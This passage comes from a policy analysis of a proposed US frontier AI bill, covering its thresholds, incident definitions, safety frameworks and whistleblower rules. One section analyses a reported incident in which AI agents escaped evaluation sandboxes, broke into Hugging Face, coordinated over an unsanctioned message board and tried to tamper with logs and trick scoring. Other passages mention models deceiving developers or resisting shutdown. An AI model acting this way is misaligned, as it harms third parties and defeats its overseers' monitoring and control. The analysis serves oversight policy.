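"Attributable to" fits the middle reading best. But under that reading, the lab would have to either predict how it will use the building or revise the figure as its use changes, and the bill doesn't specify which.

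Renting computing capacity would also produce a different total from buying it. If the lab rented the same capacity for $1 billion a year and used 40% of it for development, it would count $1.2 billion over three years instead of $2.4 billion. A buyer's payments would drop out of the 36-month window while the chips were still running.

The law also needs to specify how to count shares given to staff as pay, the purchase of a smaller company for its researchers, and free computing from an investor. "Paid or incurred" clearly covers cash wages but may not cover free computing, since the lab pays nothing for it. A start-up with $2 billion in donated computing could therefore report very low expenditures.

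The definition also covers artificial intelligence in general, including systems unrelated to frontier models. If the conglomerate spent $0.8 billion on its general-purpose model and $0.3 billion on warehouse robots, the $1.1 billion total would make it a large frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer narrower sample language that would count only spending on models trained on extensive, diverse data and meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. This would exclude the robots, but it would also give companies a reason to describe their projects as modest.

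A rule can also be too narrow. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could hide large parts of their work from oversight if they could leave out discarded branches of a project, repeated computations and everything except the main training run. It recommends counting data preparation and the larger models used in distillation, while allowing reasonable estimates. The July bill handles this fairly well because its spending test covers AI development, which includes failed experiments. The test also avoids the difficulty of deciding which model an experiment belonged to.

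As with compute, the July bill does not require rulemaking on how to count. Congress could itself decide how to treat the large items, particularly data centers and free computing, and direct the Under Secretary to publish accounting rules for the rest. Without set rules, companies near a threshold would choose whichever method gave the lowest total.

### Thresholds that officials can only raise

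Fixed figures go out of date, so the July bill lets the Under Secretary change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish the result. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule and applies only to later obligations.

The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" a threshold but has no authority to reduce one. Yet the bill also instructs the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best includes the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the others. If a lab spending $300 million turned out to present such a risk, this criterion would favor a lower spending threshold, which the Under Secretary couldn't adopt.

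The factors that the official must consider also point in different directions. Inflation justifies higher thresholds, while advances in algorithms and hardware favor lower ones because, as with compute, the same model gets cheaper to build. Over three years, 3% inflation would turn $1 billion into about $1.09 billion, while a model that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million if costs halved every year. The second effect is much larger, but the Under Secretary can't act on it. The developers that escape coverage would mostly be those a few years behind the leaders.

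The drafters may have let the agency only raise the thresholds because lowering them could extend the law to new companies without a vote in Congress. A start-up that plans its business around the $1 billion figure has a fair interest in keeping it. Congress could protect that interest by barring officials from lowering the threshold below a fixed amount, such as $250 million in spending. The 180-day delay already gives companies some warning.

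Existing laws and the June draft differ in how they keep thresholds current. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds and explicitly mentions better algorithms and hardware, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The June draft would have had the director of CAISI recommend updates to key definitions every year from 2028. These recommendations would have been weaker than rules, but the director could have proposed lower thresholds as well as higher ones. The Center for Data Innovation wants CAISI to develop a definition based on capabilities, which would keep changing as models improve.

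If Congress insists that the thresholds can be raised but not lowered, it could at least widen the two-year review. The Under Secretary now has to decide only whether an increase is warranted. Congress could also have the Under Secretary examine developers below the thresholds and report any that look dangerous.

The section also has a clerical error. It refers to subsections (k), (l), (o) and (v) of the definitions, but the bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22. Each letter's position in the alphabet matches the number of a definition, so (o), the 15th letter, refers to the 15th definition, "large frontier developer." A court would probably work this out, but the sponsors should correct the references before a markup.

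### Regulating the company or the model

The July bill combines a test for models with tests for companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for relying mainly on company tests, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The pre-product lab would be covered in any year its spending passed that figure, whatever its revenue.

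One argument for revenue and spending thresholds is that the list of companies at the frontier changes much less from year to year than the models do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together. A company could spend $5 billion on such systems and have no duties under the July bill, because no single model crossed the compute threshold.

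They also point to dangers that don't come from any one model's properties. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that lets a foreign government build powerful models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to stop risky projects. Two models can also be more dangerous together, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has that knowledge.

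Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with the way American law treats banks and drugs. Regulators can examine a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight as a result of what the bank does elsewhere. AI developers are more like banks because they change their systems constantly.

The approach would also avoid disputes over what counts as a new model. Under the July bill, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead suggest regular disclosures about dangerous capabilities across all of a company's systems, and another before any decision likely to add major capabilities or serious risks. These requirements would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a product feature.

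A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, for example through rules on common control in banking, and that an attempt would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier companies. Their argument is convincing as long as the statute defines affiliates properly, which the July bill doesn't quite do.

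A more difficult objection is that the link between money and capability may be weakening. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could focus on large companies because progress came from ever-larger pretraining runs, which required resources that governments could track. There is growing evidence that this period is ending, so rules that assume it will continue may miss their targets. Ball and Ramakrishnan start from much the same evidence and conclude that the law should rely less on training compute and more on the company.

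Who is right depends on whether the richest developers remain the most capable when methods change. So far they mostly have, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning are also expensive. But the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at only about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so the full cost was much higher, but it still suggests how cheaply a skilled team can follow the leading developers.

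Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach could miss dangerous developers behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms could build such systems, Congress could write a second set of company rules with lower thresholds. If many people could build them, the remaining options would be harsh, because strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They admit they have no very good answer, though they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

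Some advocates want financial size to matter less even among the companies that the July bill covers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier AI developers, according to AP. This would extend the audit requirement to the pre-product lab and the conglomerate, but not to a small team whose dangerous model never crossed the compute threshold. A designation power like the EU's could cover that team, but only if someone brought officials the evidence in time.

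## Defining catastrophic risk and the incidents that must be reported

Most duties in the July bill concern what it calls catastrophic risk. Large developers must write safety plans for this risk, and the Secretary of Commerce can restrict a model because of it only when it is imminent. A second term, critical safety incident, determines which events a company must report to the government.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

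A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, must materially contribute to the harm. The June draft used the same figures, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

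Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 injuries would be enough. But the bill doesn't combine harm to people with harm to property, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would fall below both thresholds. Property can be intangible, which presumably includes data, though a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. Lost sales probably don't count either. An attack that stopped card payments for two days, cost merchants $3 billion in sales and did $200 million in damage to computers and data would therefore probably fall below the property threshold.

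The harm must also come from a frontier model doing one of these things:

- giving help that is not publicly available to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or a user

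The bill's attention to cyberattacks fits its origins. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that Mythos's cyber capabilities motivated her to support the June draft.

The condition about human oversight can determine whether the same $2 billion theft is on the list. If a gang gives a model a goal and leaves it alone to steal the money, the theft is on the list. If gang members direct the model at every step, the theft is on the list only if the model's help counts as assistance with a "cyber weapon", a term the bill doesn't define.

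The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm involving other software when the model did not materially contribute. Its most important exclusion is for information that anyone can get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Repeating a textbook therefore does not count as a catastrophic risk, but combining hints from 40 papers into working instructions might, because nobody has published the instructions in that form.

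The words "other than a foundation model" stop a developer from excusing its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer. But the weapons item in the list above doesn't include these words. It requires only that the help is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a rival's free chatbot has already made the help public. The drafters could fix this by repeating the phrase there.

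### Two linked attacks

The July bill requires the harm to arise from "a single incident". The Future of Privacy Forum found the same condition in the state laws but not in the June draft.

Suppose a customer gives a frontier model a broad goal and leaves it running. On Monday the model attacks a payments company and does $600 million in damage. It finds a second company's passwords there, and on Thursday it uses them to do another $600 million in damage. Under the June draft, the losses could be added together for a total of $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold. Under the July bill, the result depends on whether the attacks are one incident or two, and the bill doesn't define "incident".

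The leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought for years over whether the attack of September 11, 2001 was one occurrence or two, with roughly $3.5 billion at stake. Courts treated it as one under policies that defined an occurrence to include a series of similar causes, while a jury found two under policies that didn't define the term.

If the hypothetical attacks count as two incidents, the developer may not have to report either. Nobody accessed or altered the model's weights, the model deceived its victims but not its developer, and it arguably stayed under its user's control. The single-incident condition matters less for safety plans, which cover what a model could do. A model that can do $600 million in damage in one attack could foreseeably do more than $1 billion in another.

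Some limit of this kind makes sense because the bill counts theft by false pretense. Without one, unsupervised AI agents that cheated 600,000 people out of $2,000 each over several years would pass the threshold. That would be serious, but it is ordinary fraud on a large scale. A drafter could cover "a single incident or a series of connected incidents", which would include the two attacks and probably exclude most unrelated scams.

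### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The July bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one requires actual harm. California's SB 53 has a similar list but requires death or bodily injury for two more kinds.

| Event | July bill | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization | No harm needed | Death or bodily injury needed |
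| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Harm needed | Harm needed |
| The developer loses control of the model | No harm needed | Death or bodily injury needed |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but the behavior must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as the July bill |

The July bill's approach to weights is clearly better, because a thief who copies a model has probably not hurt anyone within a day, when a warning would be most useful. But the wording is very broad. An employee who opened a file of weights after a permission had expired would cause a reportable incident, even if the file never left the building.

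The June draft did not require actual harm either, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that it left out deception of the developer. The July bill restored it, with an exception for tests designed to elicit such behavior. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* describes the same exception in California's law. A company can therefore try to provoke a model into lying without having to report each success. The exception doesn't apply if the model lies to its developer during a test of something else, such as coding.

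The harm category is ambiguous. If a model helps someone release a pathogen and 10 people die, it is unclear whether a catastrophic risk has "materialized" or whether that requires more than 50 victims. A company would have good reason to prefer the second reading. The bill should require a report of any death or serious injury from the listed conduct, since a mostly failed attack may be the best warning of a later one that succeeds.

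Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have companies report some dangerous capabilities as well as events. His AI Incident Reporting Act covers models that attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. It also covers capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and evidence that a model can independently speed up the development of more powerful AI. The July bill would normally leave such findings to safety plans and model reports.

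The November outline moves some way toward Moran's approach. It would expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to the Politico story that Lau and colleagues summarized. It would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models with few people involved. Incident reports don't suit self-improvement well because it may happen gradually, without an incident on any particular day. Regular disclosures would probably work better.

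### The reporting deadlines

The June draft copied California's reporting deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. The duty to report would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The July bill shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours, which matches New York and Illinois. Moran's bill allows seven days. The 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's rule, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, is less strict because it counts from "discovering" the incident. A company can't delay the federal deadline by waiting for its investigators' final report. Congress used the same 72 hours and nearly the same trigger in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies.

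The trigger still depends on what the developer has learned, so a developer with poor monitoring reports less. The drafters could start the reporting period when the developer learned the facts or would have learned them with reasonable monitoring.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. This provision has two drafting problems. First, the ordinary 72-hour period starts when the developer first has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but the 24-hour period starts when it "discovers" the incident, which may be later. Second, the 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, which a company could read to mean that it reports the most dangerous incidents to law enforcement instead of the Under Secretary. The sponsors presumably want both reports, and the words "in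 addition" would make that clear.

California lets developers send the urgent notice to a public safety agency if that is more appropriate. That seems sensible for a biological threat, where a health department might be able to do more than the police.

The ordinary report need only give the date, explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes these requirements as thin. The Under Secretary may add to them by regulation, and the Canary Institute wants Congress to require the Under Secretary to do so.

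Reports are confidential. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive them. The public can submit reports too, but the Under Secretary may choose not to review those. From 2028, Congress and the President would get a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The July bill therefore requires large frontier developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summary is due at least every three months, unless the developer and the Under Secretary agree on another reasonable schedule.

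California already requires quarterly summaries, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains how to submit them to the state's emergency services office. The state's law requires a summary of "any assessment" of this risk, so a company that made no assessment might have nothing to send. The July bill would require a summary of "an assessment", which would make it harder for a company to use the lack of an assessment as an excuse.

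A quarterly summary is too slow to warn the government of a new risk. If a company sends one on June 30 and starts using a more dangerous model on July 1, the government may not learn of the risk until September 30. The summaries are more useful as background, since an official who receives an incident report can check the summaries to see whether the company had expected that kind of problem.

Smaller frontier developers don't have to send summaries. The pre-product lab from the earlier examples, which spent $3 billion on research and sold almost nothing, would be exempt even though nearly all its use of AI is internal.

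### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test because it was serious, involved an unreleased model and, as far as is publicly known, injured nobody. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was for internal research only, and OpenAI compared its scale to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it very probably took more than 10^26 operations to train.

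OpenAI let outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and July 13. The agents had also tried to trick the evaluation's scoring system, including by trying to tamper with logs.

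The incident caused far fewer than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and nothing suggests $1 billion in property damage, so the harm category doesn't apply. The weights category would apply only if the agents had gained access to a frontier model's weights.

The deception category fits better because tampering with logs subverts monitoring. The exception for deception tests probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability. OpenAI could reply that fooling a scoring system is closer to cheating on an exam than to escaping oversight. It could also dispute whether the behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, though that would be hard to argue after the agents had broken into another company.

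Whether OpenAI lost control depends on what the phrase means. The Canary Institute interprets it to include any escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and wants Congress to write that into the bill. The incident clearly qualifies under this interpretation. A company might argue that it loses control only when it can no longer shut a model down. OpenAI could then claim that it had control throughout, because it could have stopped the agents if it had known what they were doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so its ability to shut them down was of little use.

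The Canary Institute's reading would include some trivial events, such as a coding agent opening a file outside its assigned folder. A better definition might cover any case in which a model gets into a computer, network or account its developer hadn't authorized it to use, or in which the developer can't promptly stop the model. The first part would cover the July incident but not the coding agent opening the file.

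The Canary Institute also points out a risk in counting every escape. A company that wants fewer reports could train its models not to attempt escapes, or accidentally train them to attempt escapes only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases, so officials should be careful about treating a falling number as good news.

The start of the 72 hours is harder to determine. OpenAI's security team detected unusual activity by the models, while Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without naming OpenAI as the source. On July 21, OpenAI said it had learned of its models' role "after investigating", Cyber Daily reported.

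If unusual activity had given OpenAI enough facts for a reasonable belief by July 13, its report would have been due on July 16. If it had enough facts only after seeing Hugging Face's announcement, the deadline would have been July 19, two days before its public statement. If it needed to confirm its models' role and did so on July 21, the deadline would have been July 24. The June draft would have allowed another 12 days in each case.

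The definition of loss of control also affects the deadline. If any escape counts, the 72 hours start once OpenAI has good reason to think its agents reached the internet, even if it doesn't know where they went. If the term requires something worse, OpenAI could wait until it knew about Hugging Face.

*The Courtesy Regime*, an essay by harmoniousdiscourse, argues that no law then in force required either company to disclose anything. This is probably true of public disclosure but less certain for confidential reports, because California's deception category doesn't require an injury and could have covered the attempts to tamper with logs.

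The July bill would not have made the incident public either. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored it, called the break-in the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Under the bill, the Under Secretary and participating state attorneys general would have received a report, but everyone else would still have depended on the companies to disclose the break-in.

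### Are the definitions too narrow or too vague?

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, harm that builds up gradually and most harm to minors. If a chatbot contributed to serious injuries to 60 teenagers over two years, the total would exceed the 50-person threshold, but the injuries would not come from a single incident and probably would not involve any of the listed model behaviors. The company would not have to report the injuries or address them in its safety plan.

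The sponsors answer that other laws can deal with these harms. Rep. Lori Trahan's office notes in its July summary that the bill preserves generally applicable laws, state laws protecting minors, and state rules on how businesses and individuals use AI. Obernolte said the bill is meant to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance.

This answer is fairly convincing for discrimination. A lender or employer decides how to use a model, and civil rights agencies can examine its decisions without knowing how the developer guards its weights. The answer is weaker for gradual harm. The developer may be the only company that can see the same problem across thousands of conversations, and preserving other statutes doesn't guarantee that any of them requires a report. Congress could add a separate duty to report such patterns without calling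 them catastrophic.

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer because the bill as written doesn't define "loss of control", "serious injury", "cyberattack" or "meaningful human oversight". Courts have experience with serious injury from other areas of law, but not with losing control of an AI model. The sponsors promise clear rules, yet none of the three rulemakings the bill requires would define these terms.

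*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) instead proposes that developers write a "national security case", which sets out claims about a frontier system, before publicly deploying it. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If a developer had claimed that its agents couldn't reach the internet, an agent's escape onto the internet would be reportable whether or not anyone called it a loss of control. But a developer that made few claims would have little to report, and the model in the July incident might not have had a case because OpenAI had not released it.

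Vagueness does less damage in the reporting rules than in the definition of catastrophic risk. A company that is unsure about an incident can file a short confidential report, which is a small burden compared with a possible fine. But the outcome of a disagreement over catastrophic risk could determine whether the government may order a company to stop using its most valuable model.

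## Requiring published safety plans and model reports

The July bill calls a large developer's safety plan a frontier AI framework. The bill relies on companies to make specific promises in public, and on penalties to make them keep those promises. No official has to approve the framework, or approve a model before its release.

### What a framework must contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Under the July bill, failing to follow this safety plan would itself be a violation, whereas a company could abandon a purely voluntary plan whenever it became inconvenient.

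The framework must apply to all of the company's frontier models and explain how the company does nine things. The table gives an invented example of what a company might write for each.

| What the framework must explain | What a lab might write |
|---|---|
| Use of widely accepted standards and practices | "We follow the risk management guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology." |
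| Risk thresholds | "A model crosses our biology threshold if novices using it plan a dangerous experiment correctly more than 40% of the time." |
| Assessment of each model against the thresholds | "We run this test with 100 volunteers before release." |
| Decisions on release and internal use | "A safety committee reviews the results and can stop either one." |
| Use of third parties | "An outside biosecurity firm repeats the test and tries to defeat our safeguards." |
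| Review and updating | "We review this plan every January and after any serious incident." |
| Security of unreleased weights | "Two employees must approve any copying of the weights." |
| Response to critical safety incidents | "A team on call at all hours can shut a model down." |
| Internal governance | "The chief safety officer reports directly to the board." |

This list omits two things. The first is what the company will do about a model that crosses a threshold. The fourth item refers to "such mitigation", but no item requires the company to describe its mitigations. California's SB 53 has a separate item for them, which the federal drafters seem to have lost when they adapted the list. A court would probably still expect some mitigation, because the bill's general definition of a framework mentions it, but the sponsors should restore the item.

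The July bill also omits a duty that was in the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The tenth item on the draft's list was managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around an oversight mechanism. The July bill still covers the decision on whether to use a model internally, but it no longer requires the company to explain how it manages the risk afterwards. That is an odd omission, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that same month.

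### Who chooses the thresholds

The developer sets the threshold, at least at first. Suppose that novices using the example lab's new model succeed 35% of the time. The lab's threshold is 40%, so it can release the model without extra safeguards. A competitor with a 30% threshold would have to add safeguards to a model with the same result. A third lab could set its threshold at 90% and truthfully report that none of its models had ever crossed it.

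Making the framework binding also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to withhold a model until safeguards cut the success rate below 10%. An enforceable framework could therefore end up weaker than the voluntary one it replaced.

To fix this, the July bill requires the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. The June draft only authorized the Secretary of Commerce to write such rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The change is probably the most important improvement in this part of the bill, but the text leaves room for two disputes.

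The first dispute would be over how far the rules can go. They must address every item in the list, which suggests that the Under Secretary could set the highest acceptable threshold for help with biological weapons. But the list refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", so a company could argue that the Under Secretary may require it to have thresholds but may not choose them for it.

Companies could also dispute whether the rules bind them. Section 4 requires a framework that meets its own list, and its penalties apply to violations of that section. The minimum requirements come from section 3, which section 4 doesn't mention in this context. A company whose framework met the list but not the rules could claim that it owed no penalty. A court might read the two sections together, but adding one phrase to section 4 would settle the matter.

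Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would directly require developers to test their models for serious risks, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the July bill, the testing a company must do depends largely on what it promises in its framework. A direct duty is harder to avoid by writing a weak framework, though someone must still decide which tests are good enough.

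### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, but it only has to update the framework if it decides an update is appropriate. If it makes a significant change, for example in how it assesses or reduces catastrophic risk, it has 30 days to publish a justification.

Those 30 days start when the company makes the change. The example lab could raise its biology threshold from 40% to 60% on March 1, release a model that scored 50% on March 2, and justify the change on March 31. The June draft had the same deadline but required the company to publish the changed framework with the justification. The July bill sets no date for publishing a framework changed between yearly reviews.

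In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its riskier models so that it no longer covered some kinds of insider, about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied that standard. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly, but a company with a clause like this could reduce its safeguards and still be following its framework.

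A better rule would let a company tighten its framework immediately but require 30 days' notice before loosening it. That would give officials time to object before the company released a model under the new terms.

### The report on each model

A frontier developer must publish a report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and any substantial modification, and give a way to contact the developer. It must also describe each assessment of catastrophic risk the developer made under its framework, the results, how far it used third parties, and any other steps it took under the framework.

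All frontier developers must publish model reports, but only large ones must have a safety framework. The pre-product lab from the earlier examples could publish a report that omits catastrophic risk, because it had made no assessments under a framework. Requiring every frontier developer to assess its models for a short list of dangers would fix this and cost little compared with training the models.

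The trigger for a new report also needs work, because the bill's definition of a substantial modification concerns how a model is deployed. Letting a chatbot operate a user's computer would probably count. But a company could retrain the chatbot to greatly improve its knowledge of virology and still offer it through the same website at the same price. Because the deployment hadn't changed, the company could claim that it owed no report unless the result counted as a new model. The Under Secretary must write criteria for substantial modifications, but can't easily use them to widen the statutory definition.

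A company may delay publishing its report on a model if it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. For example, it might give a model that is good at hacking to a few software companies so that they can repair their products before criminals get similar tools. The company must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment begins, and publish it when it first deploys the model without those obligations. This exception, which the June draft lacked, is sensible. But it has no time limit, so a company could sell a model confidentially for years without publishing a report.

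A model that a company uses only internally needs no public report. The government learns about its risks through the confidential quarterly summaries.

### False statements and redactions

The July bill would bar a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, in a model report about any subject the report must cover. The ban would not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a chief executive falsely told an interviewer that outsiders tested every model before release, the bill would not apply, although laws on consumer deception or securities fraud might. California's law also covers materially false statements about catastrophic risk that a company makes elsewhere.

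Companies can redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives added another ground, protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A detailed account of how a filter blocks questions about pathogens, for example, could help someone get past it. But a framework mostly describes risk-prevention mechanisms, so if this ground is read broadly, a company could redact most of the document.

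The company must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted information for at least five years. Unlike the June draft, the July bill also requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A broad redaction would therefore keep information from the public and competitors but not from the government.

Under the bill, nobody has a clear way to challenge a redaction in a framework or model report. Redactions in reports by licensed verifiers, however, must be reasonably necessary, and federal or state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review any they consider too broad. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide. The sponsors could apply the same test and review process to frameworks and model reports.

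### Registration

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Once the company has filed the statement and paid a fee, it can proceed. The Under Secretary has no power to reject a company on the grounds that its models are dangerous, so the requirement is not a license. The company must renew the filing every year, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the reported information changes materially.

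The most useful part of the statement is probably the list of owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. This could alert officials to a foreign investor with influence over a lab. A publicly traded company only has to name owners of 50% or more, and most have no such owner. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta but owns well under half its shares, so Meta's list could be empty. Securities filings already disclose large shareholders in public companies, so the higher threshold is less of a problem than it looks.

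The fees only have to cover the cost of the registry. If it cost $1 million a year and ten companies registered, each would pay about $100,000. The June draft would also have let CAISI charge large developers and licensed verifiers for its wider oversight. That seems fairer to taxpayers, because it takes expensive technical staff to read frameworks well, but not to keep a list of companies.

Failure to file costs $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI could easily afford this.

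### How well developers have kept their promises

Companies had a mixed record in 2025, when most such promises were voluntary. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that year on their commitments to the White House. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so some companies may have scored zero because they disclosed too little, not because their security was poor. Requiring companies to publish would at least make it easier to tell which was the case.

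Companies also released important models without publishing safety information at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

The July bill would address most of these problems. Calling a model experimental would not exempt a company that offered it to the public, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. The compute threshold would replace the company's own opinion of what counts as a frontier model. Penalties would run up to $1 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a six-week delay could cost up to $42 million.

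Disputes over what a framework means are harder to resolve. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own goals, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

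Whoever was right, the case shows a weakness in letting a company write the rule it must follow, since the company can also claim to know best what the rule meant. The law could require developers to publish an interpretation before relying on it. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could also standardize the terms used most in frameworks.

SB 53 has already affected what companies publish. In December 2025 Anthropic released a framework to comply with the law and kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document. This could be a harmless way to organize paperwork, but it could also let a company make modest promises in the binding document and keep its ambitious ones in the voluntary one.

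Much of the evidence on compliance with SB 53 isn't public, because the quarterly summaries and incident reports are confidential. Outsiders can check whether a company published a framework on time. Employees can often see whether the company ran the promised tests properly, or whether a manager overruled the safety committee, but outsiders usually can't.

### Protection for whistleblowers

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes his case and an open letter that he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed that June. The signers complained that confidentiality agreements silenced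 them. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signers mostly didn't involve breaking the law.

The June draft would have barred employers from firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise punishing workers, including independent contractors, for reporting what they reasonably believed was a violation of federal AI law. Workers could have reported to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or someone at the company with authority to deal with misconduct.

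A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the worker could usually sue in federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. An engineer on $300,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would get $900,000 in doubled pay. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the worker into arbitration first.

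The rules on proof might matter more than the money. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right in a case like this. The June draft used the burdens of proof from an airline whistleblower law. Under that law, the worker must show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

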